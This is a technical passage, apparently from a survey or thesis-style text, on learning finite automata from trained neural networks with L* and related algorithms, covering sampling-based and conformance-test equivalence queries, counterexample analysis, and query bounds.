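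The best average string length depends on the task. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) took random DFAs, reversed the classification of a small random fraction of strings, and ran a relative of L\* with a sampling test on the result. When they reversed 0.1% of the classifications, the learned automaton was on average 2.3 times closer to the original DFA than the noisy version was with strings of average length 9, 8.9 times closer at 99, 10.9 times at 199, and only 1.8 times at 999. They suggest that short strings do not distinguish languages well enough and that long ones lead to overfitting. They aimed to remove the noise, whereas extraction has to preserve the network's mistakes, so these figures do not show which length is best for extraction.

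Khmelnitsky and colleagues allow a separate probability for each symbol, but symbols drawn independently rarely produce deep structure, whatever their probabilities. If each bracket had a probability of 1/4 and the letters shared the remaining half, "(())" would turn up once in 256 draws of length 4, but the string of eight nested pairs would turn up only once in 4.3 billion draws of length 16.

Strings that resemble the training data do contain such structure. For brackets and email addresses, Weiss and colleagues generated valid strings with custom functions and produced many of their negative examples by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters in valid strings. An experimenter can draw test strings in the same way. The bracket strings in their training set were nested up to 11 levels deep, so similar test strings would quickly refute a hypothesis that handles only two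 levels. However, the network has already learned from such strings, and any odd behaviour may lie elsewhere.

A next-token model can generate its own test strings, one token at a time. In the three-token example from the section on membership queries, about 76% of the strings the model generates are in its language at threshold 0.1, compared with 3 of the 243 possible strings of length 5. Sampling from the model is good at finding strings that the hypothesis wrongly rejects, but much less likely to find strings that it wrongly accepts, because the model rarely generates strings outside its own language. Random walks through the hypothesis that end in accepting states help find wrongly accepted strings, but the sampling distribution then changes with each hypothesis, and so does the meaning of the guarantee.

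A cleverer search can also break the assumption that the draws are independent. Chen and colleagues had this problem when learning a model of the paths a computer program can take. If a branch requires two 64-bit inputs to both be zero, uniform inputs reach it with probability $2^{-128}$. They therefore used a tool that runs the program, picks a decision on the path it took, and computes inputs that reverse that decision. Each path then depends on earlier ones, so they restarted the tool after every $k$ paths and treated each batch as a single draw. The formula for $n(i)$ still applies, but $\varepsilon$ now bounds the probability that a *batch* contains a disagreement. One could test a network the same way, using a randomized search that restarts for each batch.

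Mixing several distributions often works best. Suppose the teacher picks one of three with equal probability before each draw, such as uniform strings, altered valid strings and strings from the model itself. If the error under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon$, the error under each of the three is at most $3\varepsilon$. Drawing three times as many strings brings that bound back down to $\varepsilon$, which is far better than relying on uniform strings to be balanced.

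### Sampling trees to test transformers

da Silva and Yovine sample trees instead of strings. The earlier method on which they build has an equivalence test that searches through a recurrent network's hidden states, and they replaced it with random sampling so that the method would also work on transformers.

In their trees, each opening bracket is a node with two branches. The left branch holds whatever is inside the brackets, and the right branch starts with the matching closing bracket, which has a single branch for whatever comes next. Empty leaves mark where branches end. For "(())", the root is the outer opening bracket, its left branch holds the inner pair, and its right branch holds the last closing bracket. Reading the labels from the root down, left before right, gives back the string.

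The hypothesis is a tree automaton, which accepts or rejects whole trees. At the $i$-th equivalence query, the teacher draws $n(i)$ random trees, where $n(i)$ is given by the same formula as before, and converts each one to a string for the transformer to classify. It returns the first tree for which the hypothesis's output differs from the answer to the membership query.

Random strings would not be enough, because different trees can give the same string. For example, swapping the two branches of the inner opening bracket in the tree for "(())" produces a different tree for the same string. The hypothesis may treat the two trees differently, and the string alone doesn't determine which one to test. $\varepsilon$ therefore limits the error on random trees, so a string with many trees counts for more than a string with few. No uniform distribution exists over infinitely many trees, so uniform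 sampling also requires a depth limit, which da Silva and Yovine set to 5 for their transformer.

The looser settings for the transformer reduce the sample at the first equivalence query from 1,199 trees to 74. Even so, the run that ended with 53 states used 13,594 membership queries. The run that ended with 2 states used 136, but its learner and equivalence test both relied on the assumption that the transformer rejects every ill-matched string, so the guarantee does not cover the transformer's actual behavior on those strings.

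## Testing equivalence with test suites from software testing

Instead of choosing test strings at random, a tester can build them from what L\* has already learned: a string that leads to each state of the hypothesis, and suffixes that tell those states apart. Engineers developed this approach long before anyone ran L\* on a network. They used it to check a device against an automaton that specified its behavior, when they could only feed the device inputs and watch its outputs. This is known as conformance testing. To answer an equivalence query, the teacher treats the hypothesis as the specification and the network as the device.

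### The three parts of a test string

Take again the three-state hypothesis for balanced brackets without nesting, with its states A (every bracket closed), B (one open) and D (dead). The test string "(())" has three parts:

- The access string "(" leads the hypothesis to state B.
- The middle part "()" explores from there and takes the hypothesis to D.
- The suffix ")" tells B and D apart, because the hypothesis accepts it from B and rejects it from D.

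The hypothesis rejects the whole string and a correct network accepts it, so it is a counterexample, the same one that partition refinement found.

The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow devised independently in the 1970s, generates such strings systematically. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, set it out for DFAs. The tester needs a set $C$ with an access string for every state of the hypothesis, and a set $W$ of suffixes such that any two states differ on at least one of them. Both sets contain ε. For a chosen number $k$, the test suite is

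$$T = C \cdot \Sigma^{\le k+1} \cdot W,$$

which means every access string, followed by every middle part of up to $k+1$ symbols, followed by every suffix.

L\* already has both sets, since its table has access strings among its rows and separating suffixes as its columns. With $k = 0$, every string in the suite is in the table, and the hypothesis already agrees with the network on all strings there. The first tests that can fail are those in the suite for $k = 1$ whose middle part has two symbols, such as "(())".

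### What passing the suite proves

Suppose the hypothesis has $n$ states and the minimal DFA $N$ for the network's language has at most $n + k$ states. If the network and the hypothesis agree on every string in $T$, they accept the same language. Testers call a suite with this guarantee $k$-complete. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) splits the proof into two steps.

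The first step shows that the tests reach every state of $N$. The hypothesis gives different answers on $W$ after access strings for different states, and the network has given the same answers, so these strings reach at least $n$ different states of $N$. If they miss any states, some transition leads from a state they reach to one they miss, because every state of $N$ is reachable. Allowing one more symbol after the access strings therefore reaches at least one new state, until none is left. At most $k$ states are missing, so access strings followed by up to $k$ symbols reach them all.

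The second step pairs each state of $N$ with the hypothesis state that the same string reaches. Paired states give the same answers on $W$. Each state of $N$ is paired with only one hypothesis state, because two different ones would agree with each other on $W$, which separates all the hypothesis's states. One more symbol takes both states in a pair to states that the suite also tests with $W$, so those states are paired too. Since $W$ contains ε, paired states either both accept or both reject, so the two automata never disagree.

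The suite has at most $|C| \cdot |W| \cdot (1 + |\Sigma| + \dots + |\Sigma|^{k+1})$ strings. This is an upper bound because different combinations can produce the same string. For a hypothesis with five states and four separating suffixes, it gives:

| $k$ | Middle parts, 2 symbols | Test strings, 2 symbols | Middle parts, 28 symbols | Test strings, 28 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 60 | 29 | 580 |
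| 1 | 7 | 140 | 813 | 16,260 |
| 2 | 15 | 300 | 22,765 | 455,300 |
| 3 | 31 | 620 | 637,421 | 12,748,420 |
| 10 | 4,095 | 81,900 | about $8.6 \times 10^{15}$ | about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ |

The suite grows only moderately with the size of the hypothesis, but increasing $k$ by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly the size of the alphabet. Testing with $k = 10$ is feasible for the binary Tomita grammars, but for brackets with the letters a–z, even $k = 3$ takes millions of strings.

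### Why the guarantee is weak for a network

A finite test suite can establish equivalence only under an assumption about the system under test. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has $N$ symbols, a system can match the specification for the first $N$ symbols and differ afterwards. The W-method assumes a bound on the number of states. They see no sensible way to choose a small bound for a black box, since every extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states.

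The situation is worse for a network. Its fixed precision gives a bound on the number of states, but one far too large to use. The size of the intended DFA gives no bound, since the 155-state hypothesis came from a network trained on a ten-state language. Muškardin describes a similar mistake in software testing, where engineers take the number of states from a specification even though bugs in the program have added more.

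Guaranteeing that a test suite catches even a single rare error can require a very large suite. Suppose the hypothesis is the correct four-state DFA for the strings without 000, and the network wrongly accepts forty 1s followed by 000. The only access string that is a prefix of this string is ε, and the longest suffix in the table is 00, so the middle part must have 41 symbols. The tester would have to choose $k = 40$, and the suite would have up to 53 trillion strings.

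Vaandrager and Melse found a more useful way to state the assumption. The second step of the proof requires only that every state of the network's DFA lies within $k$ symbols of some access string, and the number of such states can be far greater than $n + k$. Suppose the alphabet is binary and there are five access strings, whose prefixes are all access strings too. Four of their ten one-symbol extensions are access strings themselves, which leaves six new strings, and these have twelve extensions of their own. The 300 tests for $k = 2$ therefore cover DFAs of up to $5 + 6 + 12 = 23$ states, as long as every state lies within two symbols of an access string. The same calculation gives 3,949 states for 28 symbols, and 9,309 for a 55-state model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which has 13 inputs.

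The wider guarantee also holds for Wp and HSI, two refinements of the W-method that need fewer tests because they use only the suffixes needed to recognise the state the hypothesis predicts. Vaandrager and Melse give counterexamples for three other methods, H, SPY and SPYH, which are complete for a fixed number of extra states but can miss a nearby fault when the system has more extra states than that.

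For a network, this replaces the unanswerable question of how many states it has with the question of whether it can go wrong only soon after a situation that the hypothesis already represents. The second question is at least easier to think about. An error at one particular bracket depth may satisfy this condition, but the network that rejects every string of 20 or more a's does not, because its hypothesis has one state and the first rejection comes 20 symbols after the start.

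### Random middle parts

In practice, testers usually keep the three-part structure and choose the middle part at random. Muškardin describes the random-W method in AALpy, an open-source library for automata learning. It builds a fixed number of tests for each state of the hypothesis. Each test consists of the state's access string, a random middle part of a chosen length, and one suffix picked at random from $W$. With ten tests per state, a fifty-state hypothesis gets 500 tests, regardless of the alphabet's size. Other versions start tests from every transition instead of every state, but none of these randomized methods is $k$-complete.

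Access strings help most when the hypothesis and the network differ only on deeply nested strings. Suppose L\* has a hypothesis for brackets with letters that is correct to depth 7, with one state for each depth from 0 to 7 and a dead state. The suffixes ε, ")", "))" and so on up to seven closing brackets distinguish the nine states. To refute this hypothesis, a test needs a balanced string of depth 8. A test that starts from the access string of seven opening brackets and adds a two-symbol middle part succeeds only if the middle part is "()", which has probability $1/28^2$, and the suffix is seven closing brackets, which has probability $1/8$. That is one test in 6,272, or one in about 56,000 if the tests are spread evenly over the nine states. With middle parts of five symbols, letters can fill the other positions, and about one test in 750 from this state succeeds, compared with one in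 330 billion for uniformly random strings of length 50.

This advantage grows during a run. The first hypothesis often has a single state, for which random-W tests are just random strings. Each counterexample adds access strings and suffixes that help later tests explore further. Because the tests change with the hypothesis, no sampling guarantee for a fixed distribution covers the whole run.

A second method in the thesis, the transition-focus test, runs the hypothesis and the network on the same sequence of symbols and compares their outputs after each one. At each step, it picks a symbol that keeps the hypothesis in the same state with probability $p$, and otherwise picks one that changes the state. In the live states of the bracket hypothesis, letters keep the state the same and brackets change it, so with $p = 0.2$ the test picks a bracket 80% of the time. A uniform draw from the 28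 symbols would pick one 7% of the time.

### The 2022 comparison on networks

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) ran L\* with three equivalence tests: partition refinement, random sampling with Angluin's sample sizes, and tests guided by the hypothesis automaton. For partition refinement, they used the original program by Weiss and colleagues. They trained LSTM and GRU networks on random strings labelled by a known automaton, using 80% for training and 20% for validation, until each network classified every string in both sets correctly. Chapter 5 of Muškardin's thesis gives a fuller account.

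The networks for the seven Tomita grammars had two hidden layers of 50 units, and each extraction was limited to 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets. The second column gives the size of the minimal DFA under the usual definition of each language.

| Language | Intended | Refinement | Sampling | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
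| 1: only 1s | 2 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2: repetitions of 10 | 3 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3: no odd run of 1s directly before an odd run of 0s | 5 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4: no 000 | 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5: even number of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6: numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
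| 7: 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

L\* never builds more states than the network's language requires. It built 46 for the first language, so the 2-state and 25-state automata for that network were both wrong. The same reasoning applies to every language except the fourth. For the seventh, refinement stopped at two states, too few even for the intended language. Neither sampling nor refinement consistently built more states than the other. Sampling built more on four languages, and refinement built many more on the sixth.

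The thesis follows the third language more closely, in a separate run for each of the two black-box methods:

| Hypothesis | States, sampling | Strings to refute it | States, guided tests | Strings to refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2nd | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3rd | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4th | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5th | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6th | 46 | accepted | 257 | 12 |

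The third hypothesis is the intended five-state DFA, so refuting it means finding a string that the network misclassifies. Sampling needed about 24 times as many strings for this as guided tests did. The guided run then refuted its next six hypotheses with between 4 and 124 strings each, and its tenth hypothesis had 431 states, while sampling still needed tens of thousands of strings each time. Once the hypothesis has states for the region where the network makes mistakes, guided tests can start from that region, but random sampling has to reach it by chance each time.

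(The sampler's budget in this run is puzzling. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the settings that the thesis gives for its bracket experiment, Angluin's formula stops the third query after 6,685 strings. The run must have used a larger sample, which would also explain why it reached 46 states when the sampling run in the main comparison stopped at five.)

The bracket experiment tests more directly whether the other methods stop too soon. The networks learned balanced brackets, nested at most five deep, with the letters a–z. Muškardin and colleagues let refinement and sampling run until each accepted a hypothesis, then ran guided tests on that hypothesis. Refinement found two counterexamples, "))" and "(())", in a total of half a second and then stopped. Sampling, with strings of 4 to 20 symbols, found one after 8 strings and another after 2,163, and then also stopped.

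| Hypothesis accepted by | Random-W, six counterexamples | Transition-focus, six counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 0.39 to 4.77 seconds each | 0.01 to 0.03 seconds each |
| Sampling | 15 to 354 strings each, 166 on average | 1 to 14 strings each, 7 on average |

Of these 24 strings, 23 are balanced and nested at least three deep, so most of what refinement and sampling missed was ordinary nesting. This is consistent with the sampler's guarantee, because the error under the sampler's distribution could easily have been below the allowed 0.1%.

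Each counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, so both methods had certainly accepted wrong automata. It is harder to say how much better guided testing is in general, because Muškardin and colleagues measured accuracy by the number of states and did not report how often each automaton agreed with its network on a common set of strings. L\* has proved more states distinct in a larger automaton, but many of the transitions may still be wrong, especially if the time limit cut the run short. An automaton with 3,945 states could in principle agree with the network on fewer everyday strings than the five-state one.

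The tests also differed in length, since the sampler's strings in the bracket experiment had at most 20 symbols, whereas guided tests get longer as the access strings do. The networks trained on the Tomita grammars classified strings very accurately up to the lengths they had seen in training, so longer tests may find more errors whether or not a hypothesis guides them. Giving the sampler the same distribution of lengths would separate the effect of length from that of guidance. The experimenters did not try the reverse test of running refinement or sampling on the automata that guided testing had produced. They also published only one run for each setting, chosen to be close to the average, so the spread between runs is unknown.

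Refinement also did much worse on brackets than in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues, but their networks had seen deeper nesting in training, and their program started with one accepted and one rejected string. Either difference could matter, and two sets of networks are not enough to tell.

Still, it seems worth running a few thousand guided tests on any automaton that another method has accepted, since they take little compute. In a 2023 extraction competition, Muškardin and colleagues had an eight-state automaton that was 100% accurate on the organisers' test strings, but stronger tests led to one with ten states.

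### Smaller and more selective suites

Recent work tries to cut the number of tests by assuming more about the system. The measurements all come from software, mostly implementations of communication protocols, and none from neural networks.

The middle part causes the exponential growth, so it is the obvious part to reduce. Kruger, Junges and Rot give the example of a coffee machine with four inputs, two of which never change the state of the current hypothesis. Leaving those two out of the middle part cuts a suite for $k = 2$ from 112 tests to 12. An omitted input may matter in the real machine, however, so they keep several suites with different restrictions, along with the full one, and use a bandit algorithm to choose among them. Bandit algorithms are a standard method for dividing trials between options of unknown value, and this one favours the suites that produced counterexamples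 in earlier equivalence queries. The gain was limited on small and medium-sized models, but the method could learn large industrial models that could not be learned before.

Brackets with letters seem well suited to this. In the general form of their suites, only the last two symbols of the middle part range over the whole alphabet. If the symbols before them had to be brackets, the suite for the five-state hypothesis and $k = 2$ would shrink from 455,300 strings to 47,620. But one of the bracket networks in the earlier experiments apparently went wrong at a letter, so an experimenter should also run some tests from the full suite.

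*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) shortens test suites by using the fact that many programs never recover from an error. Once a connection has closed, for example, every further message also gets an error. The paper cuts each test off at the first error and proves that the shortened suite is still complete for such systems. If the tester also has an automaton that describes which inputs lead to errors, the tests can stop before the error. In a toy version of the security protocol TLS, this reduces seven tests to one. On the paper's software benchmarks, learning became about ten times faster with limited knowledge of the errors and several orders of magnitude faster with detailed knowledge.

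An ordinary acceptor does not always satisfy the assumption, because it can reject 000 and still accept a longer string that begins with 000. Ending tests at 000 would hide this mistake. But an acceptor made from a next-token model never leaves its artificial rejecting state, so the experimenter can safely end any test that reaches it.

Two further papers from 2026 are theoretical. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) gives conditions under which a finite set of inputs is enough to test a machine with a much larger range of inputs. For brackets, this would mean letting one letter stand for all 26, which is safe only if the network treats them alike. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method from DFAs to nondeterministic automata and to automata with integer weights.

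In *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tests let a wrong automaton through, which they could do because they already knew the correct ones. They used L# to learn each of 596 TLS implementations from scratch. The behavior of these implementations is described by 22 different automata with 6 to 14 states. With about 2.6 million interactions in total, 75.9% of the learned automata were wrong. A more thorough conformance check raised the total to 14.3 million interactions, and 32.6% were still wrong. These are small, deterministic programs, and a trained network may well have more states that are harder for tests to reach.

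They got better results by using automata they already had. Their program first looks for a known automaton that fits the new implementation, tests the match, and learns a new automaton only if the match fails. Starting with 11 of the 22 automata, it misidentified 0.7% of the implementations after 3.5 million interactions, compared with 32.9% after 14.2 million when learning from scratch. Someone who trains several networks on the same language could similarly try the counterexamples and access strings from one network on the next.

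## Using a counterexample and counting the queries

A counterexample proves that the hypothesis is wrong but does not identify the faulty transition. A string of 100 symbols takes the hypothesis through 100 transitions, and a single wrong one is enough to misclassify the string. The learner can search for that transition, or it can add enough of the string to its table to expose the error without a search. With long counterexamples, this choice can change the number of membership queries by a factor of ten or more.

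### Prefixes, suffixes or one suffix

Let $m$ be the length of the counterexample. Angluin's learner adds all its prefixes to $S$, which can add $m$ new strings, each with its own one-symbol extensions. In the 1990s Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli instead added all its suffixes to $E$, as columns. At least one suffix separates an extension from the access string it had been matched with, so the table is no longer closed and the learner adds a new state. $S$ therefore holds exactly one access string per state, and no two of them share a row, so the table is always consistent.

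Rivest and Schapire (1993) showed in *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* that a single well-chosen suffix is enough. Their method forms a string $c_i$ by replacing the first $i$ symbols of the counterexample $w$ with the access string of the state the hypothesis reaches after reading them. The learner compares the network's answers on $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_m$.

The first of these strings, $c_0$, is $w$ itself. The last, $c_m$, is an access string, and the network and the hypothesis classify it the same way because the table has a column for ε. The hypothesis reaches the same state on $w$ and $c_m$, so the network's classification of $c_m$ matches the hypothesis's classification of $w$. Since $w$ is a counterexample, the network must classify $c_0$ and $c_m$ differently. It must therefore classify some neighbouring strings $c_i$ and $c_{i+1}$ differently.

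The learner finds such a pair by binary search. It keeps two positions whose answers differ, asks about the string halfway between them, and keeps whichever half still has different answers at its ends. The answers may flip several times along the way, but the search still ends at one of the flips, after about $\log_2 m$ queries.

Suppose the network classifies $c_i$ and $c_{i+1}$ differently. Let $u$ be the access string after $i$ symbols of $w$, $a$ the next symbol, $v$ the access string after $i+1$ symbols and $s$ the rest of $w$, so that $c_i = uas$ and $c_{i+1} = vs$. The hypothesis has a transition from $u$ to $v$ on $a$ because $ua$ and $v$ had the same row. Adding $s$ to $E$ makes their rows differ, so the row of $ua$ no longer matches that of any string in $S$, and $ua$ becomes a new state.

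People have found this surprisingly hard to get right. Isberner and Steffen (*An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, 2014) mention that some had disputed its correctness. They reduce the problem to finding two adjacent values that differ in a sequence of 0s and 1s that starts with 0 and ends with 1. They use this to design searches that are faster in practice but have the same worst case.

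### The counterexample 000, used twice

We return to the strings without 000. The learner starts with $S = E = \{ε\}$ and a one-state hypothesis that accepts everything, and the teacher returns 000. Every prefix leads the hypothesis to the state with access string ε, so replacing a prefix just deletes it:

| $i$ | Access string | Rest of 000 | $c_i$ | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | 000 | 000 | rejects |
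| 1 | ε | 00 | 00 | accepts |
| 2 | ε | 0 | 0 | accepts |
| 3 | ε | ε | ε | accepts |

The search only has to ask about $c_1$. The answers change between $i = 0$ and $i = 1$, so the new suffix is what follows the first symbol, 00. With this column, the string 0 has a different row from ε and moves into $S$:

| String | In $S$? | ε | 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 1 |
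| 00 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | no | 1 | 1 |

The new hypothesis has two states, but both accept, so it still accepts every string. The learner can therefore use 000 again. Now the prefixes 0, 00 and 000 all lead to the state with access string 0:

| $i$ | Access string | Rest of 000 | $c_i$ | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | 000 | 000 | rejects |
| 1 | 0 | 00 | 000 | rejects |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 00 | accepts |
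| 3 | 0 | ε | 0 | accepts |

The change has moved one place to the right, and the new suffix is 0. This suffix separates 00 from 0, so 00 becomes a state. The extension 000 also has a new row, so it becomes the fourth state. The finished table has the same rows and columns as in the original run, with two columns swapped, and filling it took the same 19 membership queries.

So the learner has gained nothing yet, and $E$ no longer contains every suffix of its members, because {ε, 00} lacks 0. The earlier termination proof relied on that property. The two-state hypothesis accepts 000 even though the table records that the network rejects it. The hypothesis is also not minimal, because its two states are equivalent. This would break partition refinement, which could find no suffix to separate them.

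To fix this without new queries, the learner runs the hypothesis on the strings in its table before each equivalence query and treats any disagreement as a counterexample. Once no disagreements remain, any two states give different answers on some suffix in $E$, so the hypothesis is minimal. The learner can instead add all suffixes of the counterexample that the search found, an option Muškardin includes in AALpy. For 000, this means adding 00 and 0 together, which gives all four states at once.

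The benefit of the search appears when the counterexample is long. Suppose the teacher had returned ninety-seven 1s followed by 000. The table shows how many different strings the network would have to classify, counting the counterexample itself:

| What the learner adds | Counterexample 000 | Ninety-seven 1s, then 000 | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prefixes | 19 | 407 | 2 |
| All suffixes | 24 | 509 | 2 |
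| One suffix per search | 19 | 25 | 3 |

The leading 1s give the learner no information, and the binary search discards them after a few queries. Adding all prefixes instead creates a row for each leading 1.

Muškardin lists several other strategies. A linear search tries the positions in order from either end, and an exponential search narrows the range before a binary search begins. A simpler method, from Shahbaz and Groz, removes the longest prefix that is already in the table and uses what remains as the suffix. This takes no queries, but the suffix is usually longer. In the example, it would remove a single 1 and leave a suffix of 99 symbols.

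### Discrimination trees and TTT

An observation table also wastes queries because the learner has to fill in every suffix for every row. The network's rejection of 0001 is enough to place this string with 000, the only rejecting state, but the learner still fills in the other columns. In 1994 Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree, in which each inner node holds a suffix and each leaf holds an access string. To find the state for a string, the learner appends the suffix at the root, queries the network, follows the branch for the answer, and repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains that such a learner makes only queries that distinguish between states.

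The two searches above produce this tree:

| Node | If the network accepts | If it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ε (root) | go to node 00 | state 000 |
| 00 | state ε | go to node 0 |
| 0 | state 0 | state 00 |

To find which state 01 leads to, the learner queries 01 and 0100. The network accepts both, so 01 leads to the state ε. Placing 0001 takes one query. The whole run takes 12 membership queries, compared with 19 using the table.

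The original version follows a counterexample through the tree one prefix at a time until the tree and the hypothesis give different states. The number of queries this takes grows in proportion to $m$ or faster. Isberner and Steffen gave the first procedures for this learner whose number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the counterexample.

Binary search does not guarantee a short suffix. The suffixes in the example were short because 000 came at the end of the counterexample. If the counterexample is 000 followed by ninety-seven 1s, the same two searches return suffixes of 99 and 98 symbols. The learner then appends these to many strings, although 00 and 0 would separate the same states. Storing hidden states helps less here, since the long part comes at the end of each query.

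Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014), in *The TTT Algorithm*, deal with this by treating long suffixes as temporary. Suppose a long suffix separates two states in the tree, and reading some symbol $a$ takes them to two states that a short suffix $s$ already separates. Then $as$ separates the original two, and the learner can use it to replace the long suffix. In the example, ε separates 000 from the other states, so 0 separates 00 from ε and 0, and therefore 00 separates ε from 0. The learner can then discard the long string. Isberner and colleagues show that the memory TTT needs grows only linearly, which is the best possible.

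According to *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), the automata-learning library LearnLib now includes two "lazy" learners, one built on L\* and one on TTT. Neither keeps redundant access strings or separating suffixes.

### L# and its observation tree

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, an algorithm that uses neither a table nor a discrimination tree. L# stores all its observations in one tree, with a branch for each string it has tried. Other implementations also keep such a tree as a cache, but L# learns directly from it. Two nodes are apart if the recorded answers after them differ on some suffix. Apart nodes must belong to different states, and later observations cannot change this.

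L# divides the tree into a basis of nodes that are all apart from one another, which are the states found so far, and a frontier of their one-symbol extensions. It then applies four rules:

- If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it becomes a new state.
- If a basis node lacks an extension for some symbol, L# asks the network about it.
- If a frontier node could still match two basis nodes, L# takes the suffix that separates those two and tries it on the frontier node. The answer has to conflict with at least one of them.
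- If nothing is left to settle, L# builds a hypothesis, checks it against its own tree, and only then makes an equivalence query.

For instance, suppose the basis contains ε and 0, which the suffix 00 separates, and L# has not yet matched 01 to either one. It appends 00 to 01 and queries the result, 0100. The network accepts this string but rejects 000, so 01 and 0 must lead to different states. When L# receives a counterexample, it uses binary search to trace the conflict to a frontier node.

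Vaandrager and colleagues tested L# on models of bank cards and of security and network protocols. The models had up to 66 states, and each experiment was repeated 100 times. L\* with binary search needed the most symbols during the learning phase. Basic L# did no better than TTT, but a version that chooses each input based on the previous outputs was among the fastest on every model. This version would suit a recurrent acceptor because the experimenter can apply $f$ after every symbol and get the answers for all prefixes in a single run.

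Keeping everything can make the tree too large. The prototype failed on a model with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes. An automaton extracted from a badly trained network can also have thousands of states, although its alphabet is usually smaller.

The gap between the learners almost vanished when Vaandrager and colleagues also counted the symbols used to test hypotheses, because testing took up most of the total. In 2026, Kruger and colleagues still call the conformance check the main bottleneck, since it typically needs millions of interactions with a real system. When the teacher is a network, building hypotheses can take longer than testing them. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from an LSTM language model trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Each counterexample took less than five seconds to find,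 but the last three completed hypotheses took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build, and the next was unfinished after 53 seconds when time ran out.

Prefixes could account for some of that. The last automata were correct for up to 20 a's, and the minimal DFA for that finite language has 42 states. If the counterexamples were ab, aabb and so on up to 20 pairs, Angluin's method would have put at least 231 strings into $S$ for those 42 states.

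### Worst-case membership queries

The bounds for the table-based learners follow from counting rows and columns. Let $n$ be the number of states in the minimal DFA for the network's language and $m$ the length of the longest counterexample. A learner proposes at most $n-1$ wrong hypotheses. Because $S$ contains all prefixes of its members, a table has $|S||\Sigma|+1$ rows.

With Angluin's method, $S$ has at most $n + m(n-1)$ strings and $E$ has at most $n$. If all suffixes of each counterexample are added to $E$ instead, $S$ has at most $n$ strings and $E$ has at most $1 + m(n-1)$. With binary search, both sets have at most $n$ strings, and there are at most $n-1$ searches. A discrimination tree needs at most $n-1$ queries to place a string. Vaandrager and colleagues prove the bound for L# in the last row. They say it equals the best known bound, which TTT and L\* with binary search share.

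The last column works these limits out for a language with 20 states and 9 symbols and counterexamples of 57 symbols.

| Learner | Order of growth | Upper limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L\*, all prefixes | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert m n^2$ | 198,560 |
| L\*, all suffixes | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert m n^2$ | 196,204 |
| Kearns–Vazirani, original | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert n^2 + m n^2$ | 24,016 |
| L\*, binary search | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert n^2 + n \log m$ | 3,734 |
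| TTT and L# | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert n^2 + n \log m$ | same order |

The row for Kearns and Vazirani assumes that the learner stores its answers and doesn't repeat queries.

Real runs usually stay well below these limits. On its benchmarks, L# needed between one and four queries per transition, where the bound allows a number proportional to $n$. The table counts queries rather than symbols, but a longer query takes more network steps. The bound for L# in symbols is of order $|\Sigma| m n^2 + nm \log m$, so the counterexample length $m$ is again a factor.

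Kruger's *How to handle long counterexamples* describes a variant of L# that needs 20.5% fewer symbols than the original when long separating suffixes are frequent. Kruger also discusses whether every learner's worst case must depend on $m$, a question the bounds leave open.

### A counterexample of 57 tokens

Weiss and colleagues give the clearest evidence that counterexample length matters for networks. In one extraction from their bracket language model, a GRU with a nine-symbol alphabet, they answered equivalence queries only by sampling strings of up to 100 tokens from the model itself. In less than a second, this produced a 57-token counterexample with brackets nested four deep. L\* was still processing it when the 400 seconds ran out, and never reached a second equivalence query.

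They then repeated the extraction with samples of at most 10 tokens. This time the learner went through 23 hypotheses in the 400 seconds, and every counterexample took less than six seconds to find.

Weiss and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is the string's length. Angluin's method turns a 57-token string into a table of at least 523 rows, and every new column adds a cell to each row. The other is that the string may have led L\* into many parts of the language where the network makes mistakes, so that it had to build a large automaton immediately. A better learner would fix only the first problem. Binary search would return one suffix and soon produce a second hypothesis, but if the network's language has thousands of states, the learner would still find them later. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and Weiss and colleagues did not try TTT, although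 they recommend it.

The short counterexamples did not lead to a clean result either. The last automaton accepted `]]]}`, which the network rejects. Partition refinement on the same network had produced a tidier automaton after 128 seconds, with 26 states and many of the correct nestings up to depth 3. Its third counterexample was `[}`, which shows that a bracket of the wrong kind does not close another. The sampler never returned that string, probably because the model hardly ever generates a mismatched pair. The string has only two tokens, so the 10-token limit did not exclude it.

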